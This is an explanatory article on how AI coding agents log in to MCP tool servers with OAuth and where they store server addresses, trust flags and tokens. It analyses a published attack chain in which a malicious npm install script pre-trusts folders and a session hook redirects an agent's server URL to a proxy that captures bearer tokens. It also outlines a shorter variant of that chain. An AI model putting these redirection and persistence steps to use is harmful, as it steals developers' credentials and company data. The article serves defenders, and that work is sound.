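# Security of OAuth-backed tool-server configurations used by AI coding agents

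## What is a tool server, and how does a coding agent log in to one?

An AI coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a program that reads and edits source code and runs commands on a developer's machine. By itself, it can access little beyond the files on that machine, but much of a developer's work is in other services, such as bug reports in Jira, code reviews on GitHub and designs in Figma. A tool server is a program that connects the agent to such services. It offers the agent a list of actions (search the issues, add a comment, close a ticket) and carries them out on request. If the data is private, the server must identify the user the agent is acting for. It usually does this through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act for them at a service without giving it their password.

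An OAuth-backed tool-server configuration has two parts: a few lines of settings that hold the server's address, and the credentials the agent obtained by logging in. An attacker who changes the settings can try to steal the credentials. Whether this works depends on details of the login that most developers never see, because the agent and the browser handle nearly all of it.

Agents and tool servers communicate over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits, a fourfold rise within the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the increase still indicates growing use.

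### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the developer uses, in this case the coding agent. It creates clients that each talk to exactly one server, so an agent with five tool servers runs five clients. The servers provide the tools. According to the MCP architecture page, the host keeps the full conversation, enforces consent and handles the user's authorization decisions, while a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. The distinction between host and client rarely matters for logins, so "agent" refers to both here.

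A server can be a process on the developer's machine or a service on the network, and the two differ in almost every way that matters for security. The Model Context Protocol's transport *Overview* (2026) lists one standard transport, or way of carrying messages, for each case.

The configuration for a local server normally holds a command. The agent runs this command to start the server as a child process, and the two exchange lines of text over the process's standard input and output, as the Model Context Protocol page on this transport describes. The agent has no address to connect to and normally doesn't log in to the server with OAuth. Under the specification, these servers should take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means an API key in an environment variable.

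A remote server runs independently and can serve many clients at once. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* rules, it has a single HTTP endpoint, and the agent sends each message to that endpoint's URL as a separate POST request. Some servers use HTTP on the developer's own machine. Under the same rules, these should listen only on localhost, the machine's address for itself, so that other computers cannot reach them. Editing a local server's entry changes which program runs, while editing a remote server's entry changes where the agent's messages go. The OAuth login applies to remote servers.

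The first Model Context Protocol specification, published in November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of its core (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, and in its worked example the tool server also issued the tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June 2025 revision separated running a tool server from issuing tokens (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). Parecki (2025), who contributed to the text, explained that tool servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle user logins. The fifth and current revision came out on 28 July 2026, and its release announcement describes changes that harden the login (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The steps below follow that revision.

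### One login from start to finish

Maren, a fictional developer, works on a team that records bugs in an issue tracker. The company behind the tracker runs a remote tool server at `mcp.tracker.example` and a login service at `login.tracker.example`. Maren has added the tool server to her agent's settings and now asks the agent for the open bugs in the payments module. The agent has never contacted this server and has no credentials for it.

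In OAuth's terms, Maren is the resource owner, the person whose data is being accessed, and the agent is the client. The tool server is the resource server, which holds the data and checks credentials. The login service is the authorization server, which logs the user in, asks for consent and issues tokens. The authorization section of the Model Context Protocol allows one organisation to host the two servers together or separately. It also makes authorization optional, so some tool servers accept requests from anyone.

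The agent first sends its request without a credential, and the server replies with the HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized". This is the normal start of the login process. The reply has a header that points to a metadata document, and it may also list the scopes that the request needs. A scope is a label, such as `issues:read`, for a set of actions that a token permits. The agent must treat the scopes in the reply as authoritative for that request. If the reply lists none, the agent should ask for every scope in the server's metadata. Under the specification, that list is meant to be a minimum, but the server's operator writes it, and if it is too broad, the agent will request a token with more permissions than it needs.

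Next the agent fetches the metadata document from the tool server. If the refusal had contained no pointer to this document, the agent would have tried standard locations on the same server, in the order set by the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* page. One field in the document lists the authorization servers that the tool server relies on, and if there are several, the agent chooses one. Here the document names `login.tracker.example`. So far, all of the agent's information about where Maren should log in has come from the tool server.

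The agent then fetches a second document, this one from the login service. It lists the page to open in the browser, the endpoint that issues tokens, and the optional features that the service supports. It also states the issuer, which is the URL that identifies an authorization server. The agent must check that this value is identical to the one it used to look up the document. If a document at `attacker.example` gives `honest.example` as its issuer, the agent must reject it. If the values match, the agent records the issuer for a later check.

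The authorization server also wants to know which program is asking. In older OAuth deployments someone registered each program in advance and received a client ID for it. That works badly when any agent may meet any server for the first time. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* page sets an order of preference:

1. The agent uses an ID from an earlier registration, if it has one.
2. Otherwise it uses a client ID metadata document, if the authorization server supports them. The client ID is then itself an HTTPS URL, at which the agent's maker publishes a short file with the program's name and the addresses to which the login may return.
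3. Failing that, the agent registers itself automatically. The July 2026 revision deprecates this method, called dynamic client registration, and keeps it for older servers.
4. As a last resort it asks the user to type in the details.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) states that a metadata document identifies a client without authenticating the particular copy that is running. A program on a laptop cannot keep a secret from the laptop's owner or from the owner's other programs, and OAuth calls such a program a public client. Another program on Maren's machine could present the same URL as its own ID. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* page states that these documents cannot by themselves prevent impersonation when the login returns to localhost, and it recommends an extra warning to the user in that case.

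### The browser, the code and the tokens

The agent now builds a URL and opens it in Maren's browser. Besides the client ID, the scopes and the return address, the URL should contain three values that provide most of the login's security.

The state value is a random string that the agent sends when it starts a login and that should come back unchanged in the response. The agent should discard any response in which the value is missing or different, because that response can't be tied to a login the agent started.

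PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the code that will come back through the browser. The agent invents a random secret, the verifier *v*, and puts only a hash of it into the URL:

*challenge* = SHA-256(*v*), in a text encoding that is safe for URLs.

Nobody can feasibly compute *v* from the challenge, so a person or program that reads the URL learns nothing useful. MCP requires PKCE, and the agent must refuse to continue if the login service's metadata doesn't indicate that it supports PKCE.

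The resource parameter names the tool server the agent wants a token for, here `mcp.tracker.example`. An authorization server that supports the parameter restricts the token to that audience, meaning the one service that should accept it. The agent must send the parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it, so a request that includes it may still produce a token without a restricted audience.

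Maren enters her password on a login page at `login.tracker.example`, so the agent never handles it. A consent page then shows the name of the program and the access it requests. The authorization server must also clearly display the host name to which it will send the result, which is usually localhost for an agent on a laptop. Maren approves the request.

The authorization server then redirects her browser to an address on her own machine, where the agent is listening. The redirect carries an authorization code, which the agent can exchange for tokens. It also carries the state value and, if the server supports it, the issuer again as `iss`. The agent checks the state. Then, before sending the code anywhere, it must compare the issuer, character for character, with the one it recorded earlier.

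The issuer check is the main change of July 2026 in this part of the flow. Dissanayaka notes that the previous revision only encouraged it. The check addresses mix-up attacks, in which an agent deals with several authorization servers and a dishonest one tries to get the agent to hand over a code that an honest one issued. The table of cases on the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page leaves a gap. An agent must reject a response without an issuer if the server advertised that it sends one, but if the server did not advertise this, the agent proceeds without the check. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to require every authorization server to include the issuer.

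To exchange the code for an access token, the agent contacts the token endpoint directly instead of going through the browser. It sends the code, the verifier and, again, the resource parameter. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from the start of the login. An attacker who intercepted the code as it passed through the browser could not exchange it without the verifier.

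In return, the agent receives an access token, the credential it will send with each request. This is usually a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The agent may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can use to get new access tokens without another login. The authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token, so an agent must not assume it will get one. MCP's security rules recommend short-lived access tokens but don't specify a lifetime. For public clients such as Maren's agent, they also require rotation, which means the authorization server replaces a refresh token each time the agent uses it.

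Finally, the agent repeats its original request, this time with the header `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token. The tool server must check that the token is valid and was issued for this server. It also checks the token's scopes, then returns the list of bugs.

### After the login

The agent then sends the same header with every HTTP request to the tool server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) text of March 2025 already required the token on each request, even within one session. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so no request can rely on an earlier one. A busy agent may make hundreds of calls in an afternoon, and each one sends a usable access token to whatever is at the other end of the connection.

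When the access token expires, the tool server returns status 401 again. An agent with a refresh token can exchange it at the authorization server for a new access token without opening a browser window or asking Maren anything. She is prompted again only if the refresh token stops working or the agent needs more access. If the agent needs more access, the tool server should return status 403 and name the missing scopes, and the agent should start a new authorization for them, which the specification calls step-up. The agent requests the new scopes together with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. As a result, a token's permissions tend to grow over the life of a connection.

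The tool server may need data from another service, such as the tracker's own database interface. It must not forward Maren's token to that service, but must obtain a separate credential, so that each token goes no further than the server it was issued for. This protection depends on the tool server following the rule.

Discovery removes nearly all the typing from this process, but the agent still needs the tool server's address, which it reads from a settings file. Dissanayaka counts "no config file" among discovery's benefits, and that is right for the authorization server. Maren never entered the address of `login.tracker.example` because her agent found it in two fetches. The login does not supply the tool server's address, however. For Pi, another coding agent, Hugging Face's *MCP Key Concepts and Architecture* shows a settings file entry with a name for the server and, beneath it, a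 single URL. Maren's agent has a similar entry, in her home directory or in the project. Her agent sent its first request to that URL, got the name of the login service from the server there, and now sends her access token to the same URL with every call.

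## Where do coding agents keep server addresses, approvals and tokens?

Coding agents generally keep the addresses of their tool servers in plain text files, which people can edit by hand and share with a team. They record an approval as a trust flag, which shows that the user has accepted a folder or server, so that the agent doesn't ask again in later sessions. They save login tokens either in another plain text file or in an encrypted store run by the operating system, such as the macOS Keychain.

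The Claude Code entries in the table below come mainly from Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* and *Authentication*, and the Codex entries mainly from OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* and *Sample Configuration*. The tilde (~) stands for the user's home directory.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User-level addresses | `~/.claude.json` | `~/.codex/config.toml` |
| Project-level addresses | `.mcp.json` in the project's root directory | `.codex/config.toml` in a trusted project |
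| Trust flags | `~/.claude.json` for folders; settings files can also approve project servers | `~/.codex/config.toml` (2025 versions) |
| Tool-server tokens on macOS | Probably the Keychain, with `~/.claude/.credentials.json` as the fallback | Keychain if available, otherwise a file in `~/.codex` |
| Tool-server tokens on Linux | `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, in plaintext | System keyring if available, otherwise a file in `~/.codex` |
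| Tool-server tokens on Windows | Probably `.credentials.json` in the user's `.claude` folder | System credential store if available, otherwise a file in `.codex` |

### Claude Code's files and their order

By default, `claude mcp add` saves a server as a "local" entry. It applies to one project, but Claude Code stores it in `~/.claude.json`, under that project's path. "User" entries are in the same file and apply to every project. Only "project" entries are in the repository, in `.mcp.json`, which the whole team shares.

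If one server name appears in several places, Claude Code chooses the local entry over the project entry, and the project entry over the user entry. It uses the whole entry and doesn't merge fields from the others. Suppose Maren has a user-level entry called `tracker`. A program could redirect it without changing that entry by adding a local one with the same name and a different address. Claude Code would warn about the conflict in `claude mcp list` and in its `/mcp` panel, where Maren could notice it if she looked. If the program instead changed the address in her existing entry, there would be no conflict to warn about.

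The URL in `.mcp.json` can contain an environment variable, so the server's real address may depend on Maren's shell settings, and a person reviewing the file would see only the variable's name. An entry can also set `authServerMetadataUrl`, which replaces the normal discovery of the authorization server, so the file also determines where Maren logs in.

In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a project-level server from `.mcp.json`, since the server may come from someone else. It doesn't ask about servers in `~/.claude.json`, which the user has presumably added. Non-interactive runs can't show a prompt, and they load project servers without approval. An approval in the user's own `~/.claude/settings.json` applies even in a folder the user has never trusted.

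These are the default locations. Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` moves both `.claude.json` and the `.claude` directory, so a security tool that watches only the default paths can miss the files in use.

### Codex, Cursor, VS Code and Gemini CLI

The Codex command-line tool and its editor extension share one configuration. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, command-line options override project files, which override any profile the user has selected, which overrides the user's main `config.toml`. Among project files, the one closest to the working directory takes precedence.

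Codex ignores a project's configuration files until the user trusts the project. Even then, it refuses certain keys from them, including those that change the model provider's address. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* does not list `mcp_servers` among the refused keys, so a trusted project can supply a tool server's address.

Codex's `mcp_oauth_credentials_store` setting controls where it stores OAuth tokens for tool servers. The default, `auto`, uses the operating system's keyring if there is one and otherwise a file in the Codex home directory, according to the code in OpenAI's *Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*, which introduced the setting. A user can choose `keyring` to rule out the file. Codex's own login defaults to `file`, so a machine with a working keyring may protect a Jira server's token better than the OpenAI one.

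According to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI MCP OAuth*, the token stores are Keychain Access on macOS and the Secret Service on Linux. Vaughan also notes that `codex mcp logout` deletes the tokens from every store but leaves `config.toml` unchanged. Logging out therefore doesn't repair a changed server address.

The most detailed account here of Cursor and VS Code comes from Netwrix, a security vendor. Its *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 AI tools and lists `~/.cursor/mcp.json` as Cursor's user-level file, with the same structure as Claude Desktop's. It found that the file may contain tokens that the user typed in, but it doesn't establish where Cursor stores tokens from an OAuth login.

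VS Code offers its extensions an encrypted database called SecretStorage, whose key is in the operating system's keychain. Netwrix lists tool-server credentials among the secrets stored there. It also points out that extensions run without a sandbox and that a malicious one can read other extensions' secrets. The popular extension Cline instead keeps its tool-server settings in a plaintext file that VS Code's Settings Sync can upload to the cloud.

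VS Code keeps its project-level server configuration in `.vscode/mcp.json`, and Cursor keeps its own in `.cursor/mcp.json`. The 2025 versions of Google's Gemini CLI read server addresses from `~/.gemini/settings.json` and the project's `.gemini/settings.json`, and kept tool-server tokens in a separate file in `~/.gemini`. These products change quickly, so a defender should check the installed version before relying on any of these paths.

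### Are Claude Code's tokens in `~/.claude.json`?

Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (7 May 2026) reports that Claude Code stores tokens in plaintext in `~/.claude.json`, which also holds the trust flags. The post describes an attack that redirects a tool server's address, but does not specify a Claude Code version or operating system.

The clearest evidence against this location comes from Linux. SecretSpec, a project that makes secrets-management software, logged in to several remote tool servers with Claude Code 2.1.257 and inspected the files. Its *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that the tokens are in the `mcpOAuth` section of `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, along with each server's name and address. SecretSpec promotes its own software as the remedy, but anyone with a Linux machine can repeat the check. Mitiga is therefore right that Claude Code stores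 the tokens in plaintext on Linux, at least in this version, but wrong about which file holds them.

According to Anthropic's *Authentication* page, Claude Code stores credentials in the encrypted Keychain on macOS. If a write fails, for example because the Keychain is locked during a remote SSH session, Claude Code stores the login in `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, as on Linux. The page covers the user's login to Claude and doesn't mention tool-server tokens. Netwrix cites a bug report in which the reporter's Keychain entry contained the `mcpOAuth` field but not the main login, so Claude Code was storing tool-server tokens in the Keychain on that machine. This is good evidence that Claude Code normally keeps these tokens there on macOS, though one report can't show that every version does.

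Token storage is least certain on Windows. Anthropic documents a `.credentials.json` file in the user's profile directory, which by default only that user's account can access. Claude Code probably stores tool-server tokens there too, since it keeps both kinds of credential together on Linux, but neither Anthropic's documentation nor SecretSpec's test confirms this.

Anthropic's wording may have caused some of the confusion. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* still listed "your OAuth session" among the contents of `~/.claude.json`. By October, the corresponding page listed "account details" instead. The older phrase most naturally refers to the user's session with Claude, but a reader could also have taken it to include tokens for Jira or GitHub. Anthropic's page on tool servers says that Claude Code stores those tokens "securely" but doesn't say where.

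Mitiga found and tested the problem in March and April 2026. Judging by the version numbers in Anthropic's documentation, 2.1.257 appears to have come out months later. An earlier version may have behaved as Mitiga describes, but nobody can check without knowing which version Mitiga tested.

A different kind of token can end up in `~/.claude.json`. Some services give the user a fixed access token to paste into the configuration as a header, as in Anthropic's example for GitHub. For a user or local entry, Claude Code saves this token in `~/.claude.json` with the rest of the entry. It also backs up the file before writing to it and keeps the five most recent backups in `~/.claude/backups`, so a pasted token may remain there for a while after the user deletes it from the file.

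### Why shared permissions matter

On Linux, Claude Code gives its credentials file the mode `0600`, which lets the owner read and write it and blocks other ordinary accounts. The mode doesn't restrict which of the owner's programs can use the file. Maren's editor runs under her account, and so does an install script, which a package manager such as npm runs automatically when she installs a package. Either could read the credentials file or rewrite `~/.claude.json`.

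File permissions can also be weaker than `0600`. Netwrix found that under WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows, files on the Windows drive appear by default with permissions that let every Linux account read and write them.

Tokens are better kept in an operating-system credential store than in a plaintext file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) called such stores far preferable, even when only the owner can read the file. The degree of protection depends on the system. According to OpenAI's comment on the Codex setting, only Codex can read its keyring entries unless the user grants another program access. For VS Code, however, Netwrix says any program running as the user can get the key from the keychain.

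None of this protects the server's address. Suppose Maren's token is in the Keychain and no other program can read it. The agent still reads the address from `~/.claude.json`, which any program running as Maren can change. Claude Code stores OAuth logins separately for each endpoint, so the changed entry should have no saved token and Maren would have to log in again. Even if the Keychain protects her old token, it doesn't control where the agent sends her to get a new one.

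The trust flags add to the problem because they are in the same file. A single write to `~/.claude.json` can redirect the agent's traffic and also record that Maren has accepted a folder she has never opened, so the prompt that might have made her stop and look doesn't appear. If the flags were stored where ordinary programs couldn't write, the attacker would need a second, harder step. Claude Code does let an organisation's administrators put settings and server lists in system directories such as `/etc/claude-code/`, which normally take administrator rights to change.

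Claude Code doesn't automatically approve its own writes to a set of protected paths, except in its most permissive modes. Codex keeps the project's `.codex` directory read-only while it works in some environments. These restrictions apply only to the agent's own actions, so they don't stop an install script that runs outside it.

Anyone who can get a change into the repository can also edit its project-level files. These files are much easier to study from outside, because many of the repositories are public.

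### What public configuration files contain

In September 2026, the security company Hush Security reported on about 82,000 tool-server configuration files from public GitHub repositories. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* summarises the study. The researchers searched for the filenames that major coding agents use, then checked each place where a credential could go, such as an environment value or an authentication header. They found an actual secret in 12% of these places. The rest were empty or held something else, such as a placeholder or a reference to an environment variable.

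More than half of the secrets (55%) had no recognisable token format, so the researchers identified them by judging the name of the setting, the length of the value and how random it looked. They didn't test any of the credentials, so some may no longer work.

Of the secrets found, 24% were of types that give broad access and are designed never to expire, so they would be valuable if they still worked. Deleting a secret from the file may not end the exposure, because Git keeps earlier versions, but revoking it at the service does. Hush examined the history of 7,681 configurations with credentials and found 243 (about 3%) in which someone had removed a secret from the current file but an earlier commit still contained it. The true figure may be higher, since the search went back at most seven revisions.

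Hush treats its figures as lower bounds because GitHub's search leaves out forks and limits the results for each query. That is reasonable for the number of exposed secrets, but the 12% share of slots could be too high or too low, depending on how typical the sampled files are. The 12% figure also doesn't measure the share of files or developers that expose a secret.

The sample covers only public repositories, so it can't be used to determine what is on private machines. `~/.claude.json` and `~/.codex/config.toml` are in home directories and normally never reach GitHub. These files may contain more secrets than the public ones because people are less careful with files they don't expect to share, or fewer because people who log in with OAuth don't need to add secrets by hand.

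The survey also doesn't measure how often OAuth tokens leak. An entry for an OAuth server normally has no field for a credential, because the agent saves the tokens elsewhere after the login. Some of the unrecognised bearer tokens could be OAuth tokens pasted by hand, but the published figures don't count these separately. Maren's entry for the tracker contains no secret, so it would pass the survey's test even if the URL were an attacker's.

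## How does one changed address let an attacker capture tokens?

A coding agent sends its access token to whatever address its configuration file gives for the tool server. If a program replaces that address with the address of a proxy server, the agent's requests, and the tokens in them, go to the proxy first. The proxy forwards each request to the real tool server and returns the answer, so the developer still gets the list of bugs she asked for. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which traffic passes through the attacker, who can read or change it while both ends seem to work normally.

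Mitiga demonstrated the attack in May 2026 on Claude Code and the tool server of Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira and the team wiki Confluence.

### From a package to a captured token

Mitiga's attack chain starts when a developer installs an npm package that looks like a small utility. The package's install script sets trust flags in `~/.claude.json` for the folders where developers commonly keep cloned repositories. Each flag is tied to a folder's path, so the script can set it before the folder contains a repository. The script can also approve tools in advance, but the attack doesn't need that.

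The developer then clones a repository into one of these folders and starts Claude Code there. The repository contains a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its work. This one runs on the `SessionStart` event, when a session begins or resumes. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, an interactive session runs no hooks from settings files until the user accepts the trust dialog for the folder or a parent folder that covers it. The install script has already set that flag, so Claude Code skips the dialog and runs the hook with the user's full permissions.

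The hook edits the list of tool servers in `~/.claude.json`. It replaces Atlassian's official address with one on localhost, where mitmproxy, a common tool for inspecting web traffic, is listening. The next time Claude Code connects to the Atlassian server, it reads the new address and contacts the proxy. Once the agent has logged in, it puts an access token in the header of each request, where the proxy can read it. Mitiga's screenshot of an intercepted request shows the token in the `Authorization` header as the session starts.

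The hook runs again at later session starts and restores the proxy's address if someone has corrected it.

| Step | What the user sees | What the agent finds | What Atlassian receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The install script sets trust flags | An ordinary package installation | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| The user opens the repository | No trust dialog | A folder marked as trusted | Nothing |
| The hook changes the address | Normally nothing | A valid entry under the usual name | Nothing |
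| The agent connects to the proxy | Probably a request to log in again | A server with no saved login | A login by the real user |
| The proxy forwards requests | The usual Jira results | Correct answers | Valid requests with a valid token |
| The hook runs again | Normally nothing | The proxy's address, even after a correction | Nothing unusual |

The hook can run unnoticed because Claude Code never shows a successful hook's output in the transcript. Anthropic says the output goes to a debug log, which few developers are likely to read without a reason.

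### Why the integration keeps working

The proxy has one connection to the agent and another to Atlassian, and nothing is technically wrong with either. HTTPS doesn't expose the changed address, because a certificate shows only that a server controls the name in the URL. An attacker who uses their own domain in the URL can get a valid certificate for it, and a plain HTTP address on localhost has no certificate to check.

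The login can look normal too. If the proxy passes on Atlassian's metadata unchanged, the agent opens Atlassian's real login page in the browser. The user enters her password there and approves a request from a program she uses. The proxy never handles the password, but the agent then sends it the resulting token. MCP includes checks meant to tie a token to the right server, but they did not stop Mitiga from capturing a working token.

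Atlassian accepts a valid bearer token from anyone who presents it. The forwarded requests may even come from the expected network address. In the demonstration, the proxy ran on localhost, so its requests to Atlassian would come from the same machine as the agent's. Mitiga writes that Claude Code's network calls leave through Anthropic's network, but that can't be true of this connection, because a computer at Anthropic could not reach localhost on the developer's machine.

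To use a local proxy, the attacker must keep a program running on the victim's machine and have it send the captured tokens out. Mitiga doesn't describe how an attacker would start that program. A proxy on the internet requires no extra program on the machine, but Atlassian would receive the requests from an unfamiliar address.

Users of current versions of Claude Code probably see a sign of the redirection, so Mitiga's claim that it is invisible in the user's interface is too strong. Claude Code has no saved login for the proxy's address, so it should prompt them to log in. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.193 it has also shown a notice at startup when a server needs authentication. The sign is weak, though, because logins also expire for ordinary reasons and a developer will usually just log in again.

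### How good is the evidence?

There is good evidence that the attack can work. Mitiga shows the install script, the hook's settings, the server entry before and after the change, and the intercepted request. It then shows Claude Code using the captured token to look up the user's account and list recent Jira tasks, so the token was valid. Anthropic's documentation independently supports several of the steps. It lists server configurations and trust decisions among the contents of `~/.claude.json`, and its page on hooks confirms that a trusted folder's hooks run with the user's permissions.

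Mitiga's demonstration is the only evidence here that a login to Atlassian succeeds through a proxy. The documentation can't show this, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking* retells Mitiga's findings and reports no test of its own.

The demonstration covers one agent and one service. Another service might reject a login that began at the wrong address, and another agent might check more before it sends a token. Mitiga gives no success rate and reports no real victims, so a company can't use its post to estimate how likely the attack is. The test took place in spring 2026, before the July revision of MCP made the login checks stricter. The same attack might fail against an agent and a service that both follow the new rules.

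Mitiga sells software that detects misuse of online services, and its post ends with an invitation to talk to the company, so it has a reason to present the attack as hard to notice and stop. The screenshots are still good evidence of what happened in the test, but broader claims such as "invisible" are more open to doubt.

The consent screen in Mitiga's demonstration lists permissions for Jira, Confluence and the user's profile. A stolen token with those permissions could expose a great deal of company information, but it wouldn't open the same developer's GitHub or Figma account. The attacker would have to redirect the servers for those tools as well. Some press coverage goes further than Mitiga, with SecurityWeek describing a stolen token as, in effect, a master key to every tool connected to Claude Code.

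### Is the cloned repository necessary?

Mitiga says the attacker needs one successful npm install on a machine where Claude Code logs in to its tool servers with OAuth. But the chain it describes also requires the developer to clone a repository that contains the hook, put it in one of the prepared folders and start Claude Code there. Mitiga doesn't explain how the attacker would get the developer to choose that repository.

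The post is also inconsistent about which code changes the address. In its second step, the install script edits the server entry, but in its third step, the repository's hook does. SecurityWeek attributes the change to the install script alone and doesn't mention the repository.

The attack does not need the repository. The install script could change the server address in the same write to `~/.claude.json` that sets the trust flags. It could also make the change last by adding a hook to `~/.claude/settings.json`, which applies to all of the user's projects. These hooks, too, run only after the user trusts the folder, but most developers have already trusted the folders they work in, so this version does not need the false trust flags for those folders.

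So Mitiga is right that one package install can be enough, although its own demonstration took a longer route. A defender who looks only for suspicious repositories would miss the shorter route.

Even the shorter route works only if the developer logs in again after the change and then uses the integration. The script must also change the entry that Claude Code uses. Changing only the user-level list would not affect a server that the developer added with the default settings, because the entry stored for her project takes precedence. Someone checking a machine should therefore read every server entry in the file, not only the user-level ones.

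### How rewriting keeps the attack going

Suppose Maren notices a strange address for her issue tracker and changes it back. If the attacker has installed a session-start hook, the hook replaces the address again the next time she starts Claude Code. If Claude Code reads its server list before the hook finishes, that session uses the right address, but the next one connects to the proxy again. The hook also runs when she clears the conversation or Claude Code compacts it to save space, so it may undo her correction during a long session.

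Revoking the token has the same problem. Maren's agent can no longer use the old token, so she logs in again, and the agent sends the new token to the proxy. Mitiga therefore warns that token rotation helps only after someone has removed the hook and the changed address.

To refresh a token, the agent contacts the authorization server. If the proxy has passed on the real metadata, that request goes directly to the real service. The proxy receives the new access token a moment later, when the agent uses it in a request to the tool server. Mitiga says that the next OAuth refresh reaches the proxy, which isn't quite how the protocol works.

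The request in Mitiga's screenshot contains an access token. To capture the refresh token too, the proxy would have to interfere with the login, for example by sending the agent to a false token endpoint, and Mitiga doesn't show that. An attacker with only access tokens loses access when the last captured token expires, soon after the redirection ends, and so has a strong reason to keep rewriting the address.

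A hook in a repository's `.claude/settings.json` applies only to that project. Mitiga says the hook runs every time Claude Code loads, which would be true if it were in the user's own settings and the folder were trusted. If Maren never opens the repository again, the hook stops running, but the address it last wrote stays in her home directory. If the entry is at user level, it keeps redirecting the agent in her other projects until she corrects it.

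### What does interception add to reading the token from a file?

SecretSpec found Claude Code's tool-server tokens in plaintext on Linux, where an install script could copy them directly. It isn't obvious why an attacker would use a proxy instead.

 Mitiga's answer is that an ordinary malicious package takes what it can find during installation and then stops, while its own chain continues.

That comparison is fair for malware that copies the credentials file once. A copied access token works only until it expires, and a copied refresh token may last longer, but only until the next rotation. Once either Maren's agent or the attacker refreshes, the other's copy should stop working. Anthropic says that Claude Code immediately shows a notice when a server rejects its refresh token. An attacker who intercepts tokens avoids this conflict, because the agent does all the refreshing and the attacker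 receives each new access token as the agent uses it.

The proxy's advantage mostly disappears if the malware copies the credentials file repeatedly. A hook that can rewrite an address at every session start can also copy the file each time, so the attacker would get new tokens after each rotation without needing the proxy.

Copying the file gives the attacker every token in it at once, including refresh tokens and tokens for services that Maren rarely uses, without changing an address or causing a new login. A proxy captures tokens only for the servers the attacker has redirected, and only when the agent uses them. On a Linux machine with plaintext tokens, an attacker who wants quick access would do better to copy the file.

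Interception may be more useful to an attacker when the tokens are in an operating-system credential store, such as the macOS Keychain. The store may ask for the user's password when an unfamiliar program tries to read a token. *[MCP] Add support for MCP Oauth credentials*, a change to Codex, describes this problem during testing, where the store might ask for a password because each new build counted as a different program. Malware could face the same prompt. An attacker using a proxy doesn't have to open the store, because the agent obtains a token through a new login and sends it out itself.

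How much interception helps an attacker depends on where the tokens are stored. Netwrix found that any program running as the user can get the key to VS Code's encrypted secrets, so interception would add little there. Mitiga describes the tokens as plaintext and reports no test against a keychain, so the benefit to an attacker on a Mac is plausible but untested.

A proxy can also read the bug reports and wiki pages that pass through it, and it could change them before they reach the agent, although Mitiga demonstrates only the capture and use of a token. If the proxy is on the internet, the attack can continue after the malicious package and its hook are gone, because it needs only the wrong URL in the agent's settings. Malware that repeatedly copies a file, by contrast, has to stay on the machine, where a scanner might find it.

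## Which of OAuth's protections work here, and which do not?

Most of OAuth's protections stop outsiders from interfering with a login between the agent and the address in its settings, but they don't verify that the address is correct. If an attacker changes the address, the TLS certificate, PKCE and the state value all still pass their checks. The attack can still fail if the login service refuses to issue a token for an unknown address, or if the real tool server rejects a token meant for another address.

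Suppose a program has changed the address in Maren's entry from `mcp.tracker.example` to `proxy.example`, which the attacker controls. Her agent has no token for the new address, so it starts a login, and the proxy supplies the information that used to come from the tracker's tool server. Mitiga tested such an attack only as a whole, so the result for each check below is deduced from the specifications.

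The OAuth standards describe the danger but don't say how an agent should get the right address. *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (RFC 9728), by Jones, Hunt and Parecki, defines the document in which a tool server lists its login services. How a client learns the tool server's address is out of scope, though the RFC mentions manual configuration as one possibility. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, also publishes a guide to attacks on OAuth. That guide, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, includes an attacker who obtains an access token because a misconfiguration sent it to the attacker's server.

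### Certificates, PKCE, state and the issuer

A TLS certificate protects against an attacker on the network, such as the operator of a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot, who diverts traffic for the right name to the wrong machine. It does not help here, because the name itself is wrong and the attacker can get a valid certificate for it. A strict agent would refuse a localhost proxy that uses plain HTTP, because Jones and colleagues define a tool server's identifier as an HTTPS URL. But some legitimate tool servers run on localhost without HTTPS, so agents have a reason to allow it. The attacker can also put the proxy on the internet and use HTTPS.

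PKCE protects against someone who reads the authorization code on its way through the browser, for example from the browser's history or a log. It doesn't prevent theft when the address has been changed, because the agent itself sends the code and the verifier to the token endpoint. If the endpoint is genuine, the agent receives a token and passes it to the proxy. If the attacker runs the endpoint, the attacker receives the code and the verifier together.

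The state value protects against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes the user's browser deliver a response to a login that the user's program never started. Maren's agent did start this login, so the value matches.

The issuer check (RFC 9207) protects against a dishonest authorization server that tries to obtain a code issued by an honest one. If the proxy sends the agent to the tracker's real login service, the code comes from the service the agent expects, so the check passes. The check helps only if the attacker also interferes with the login details.

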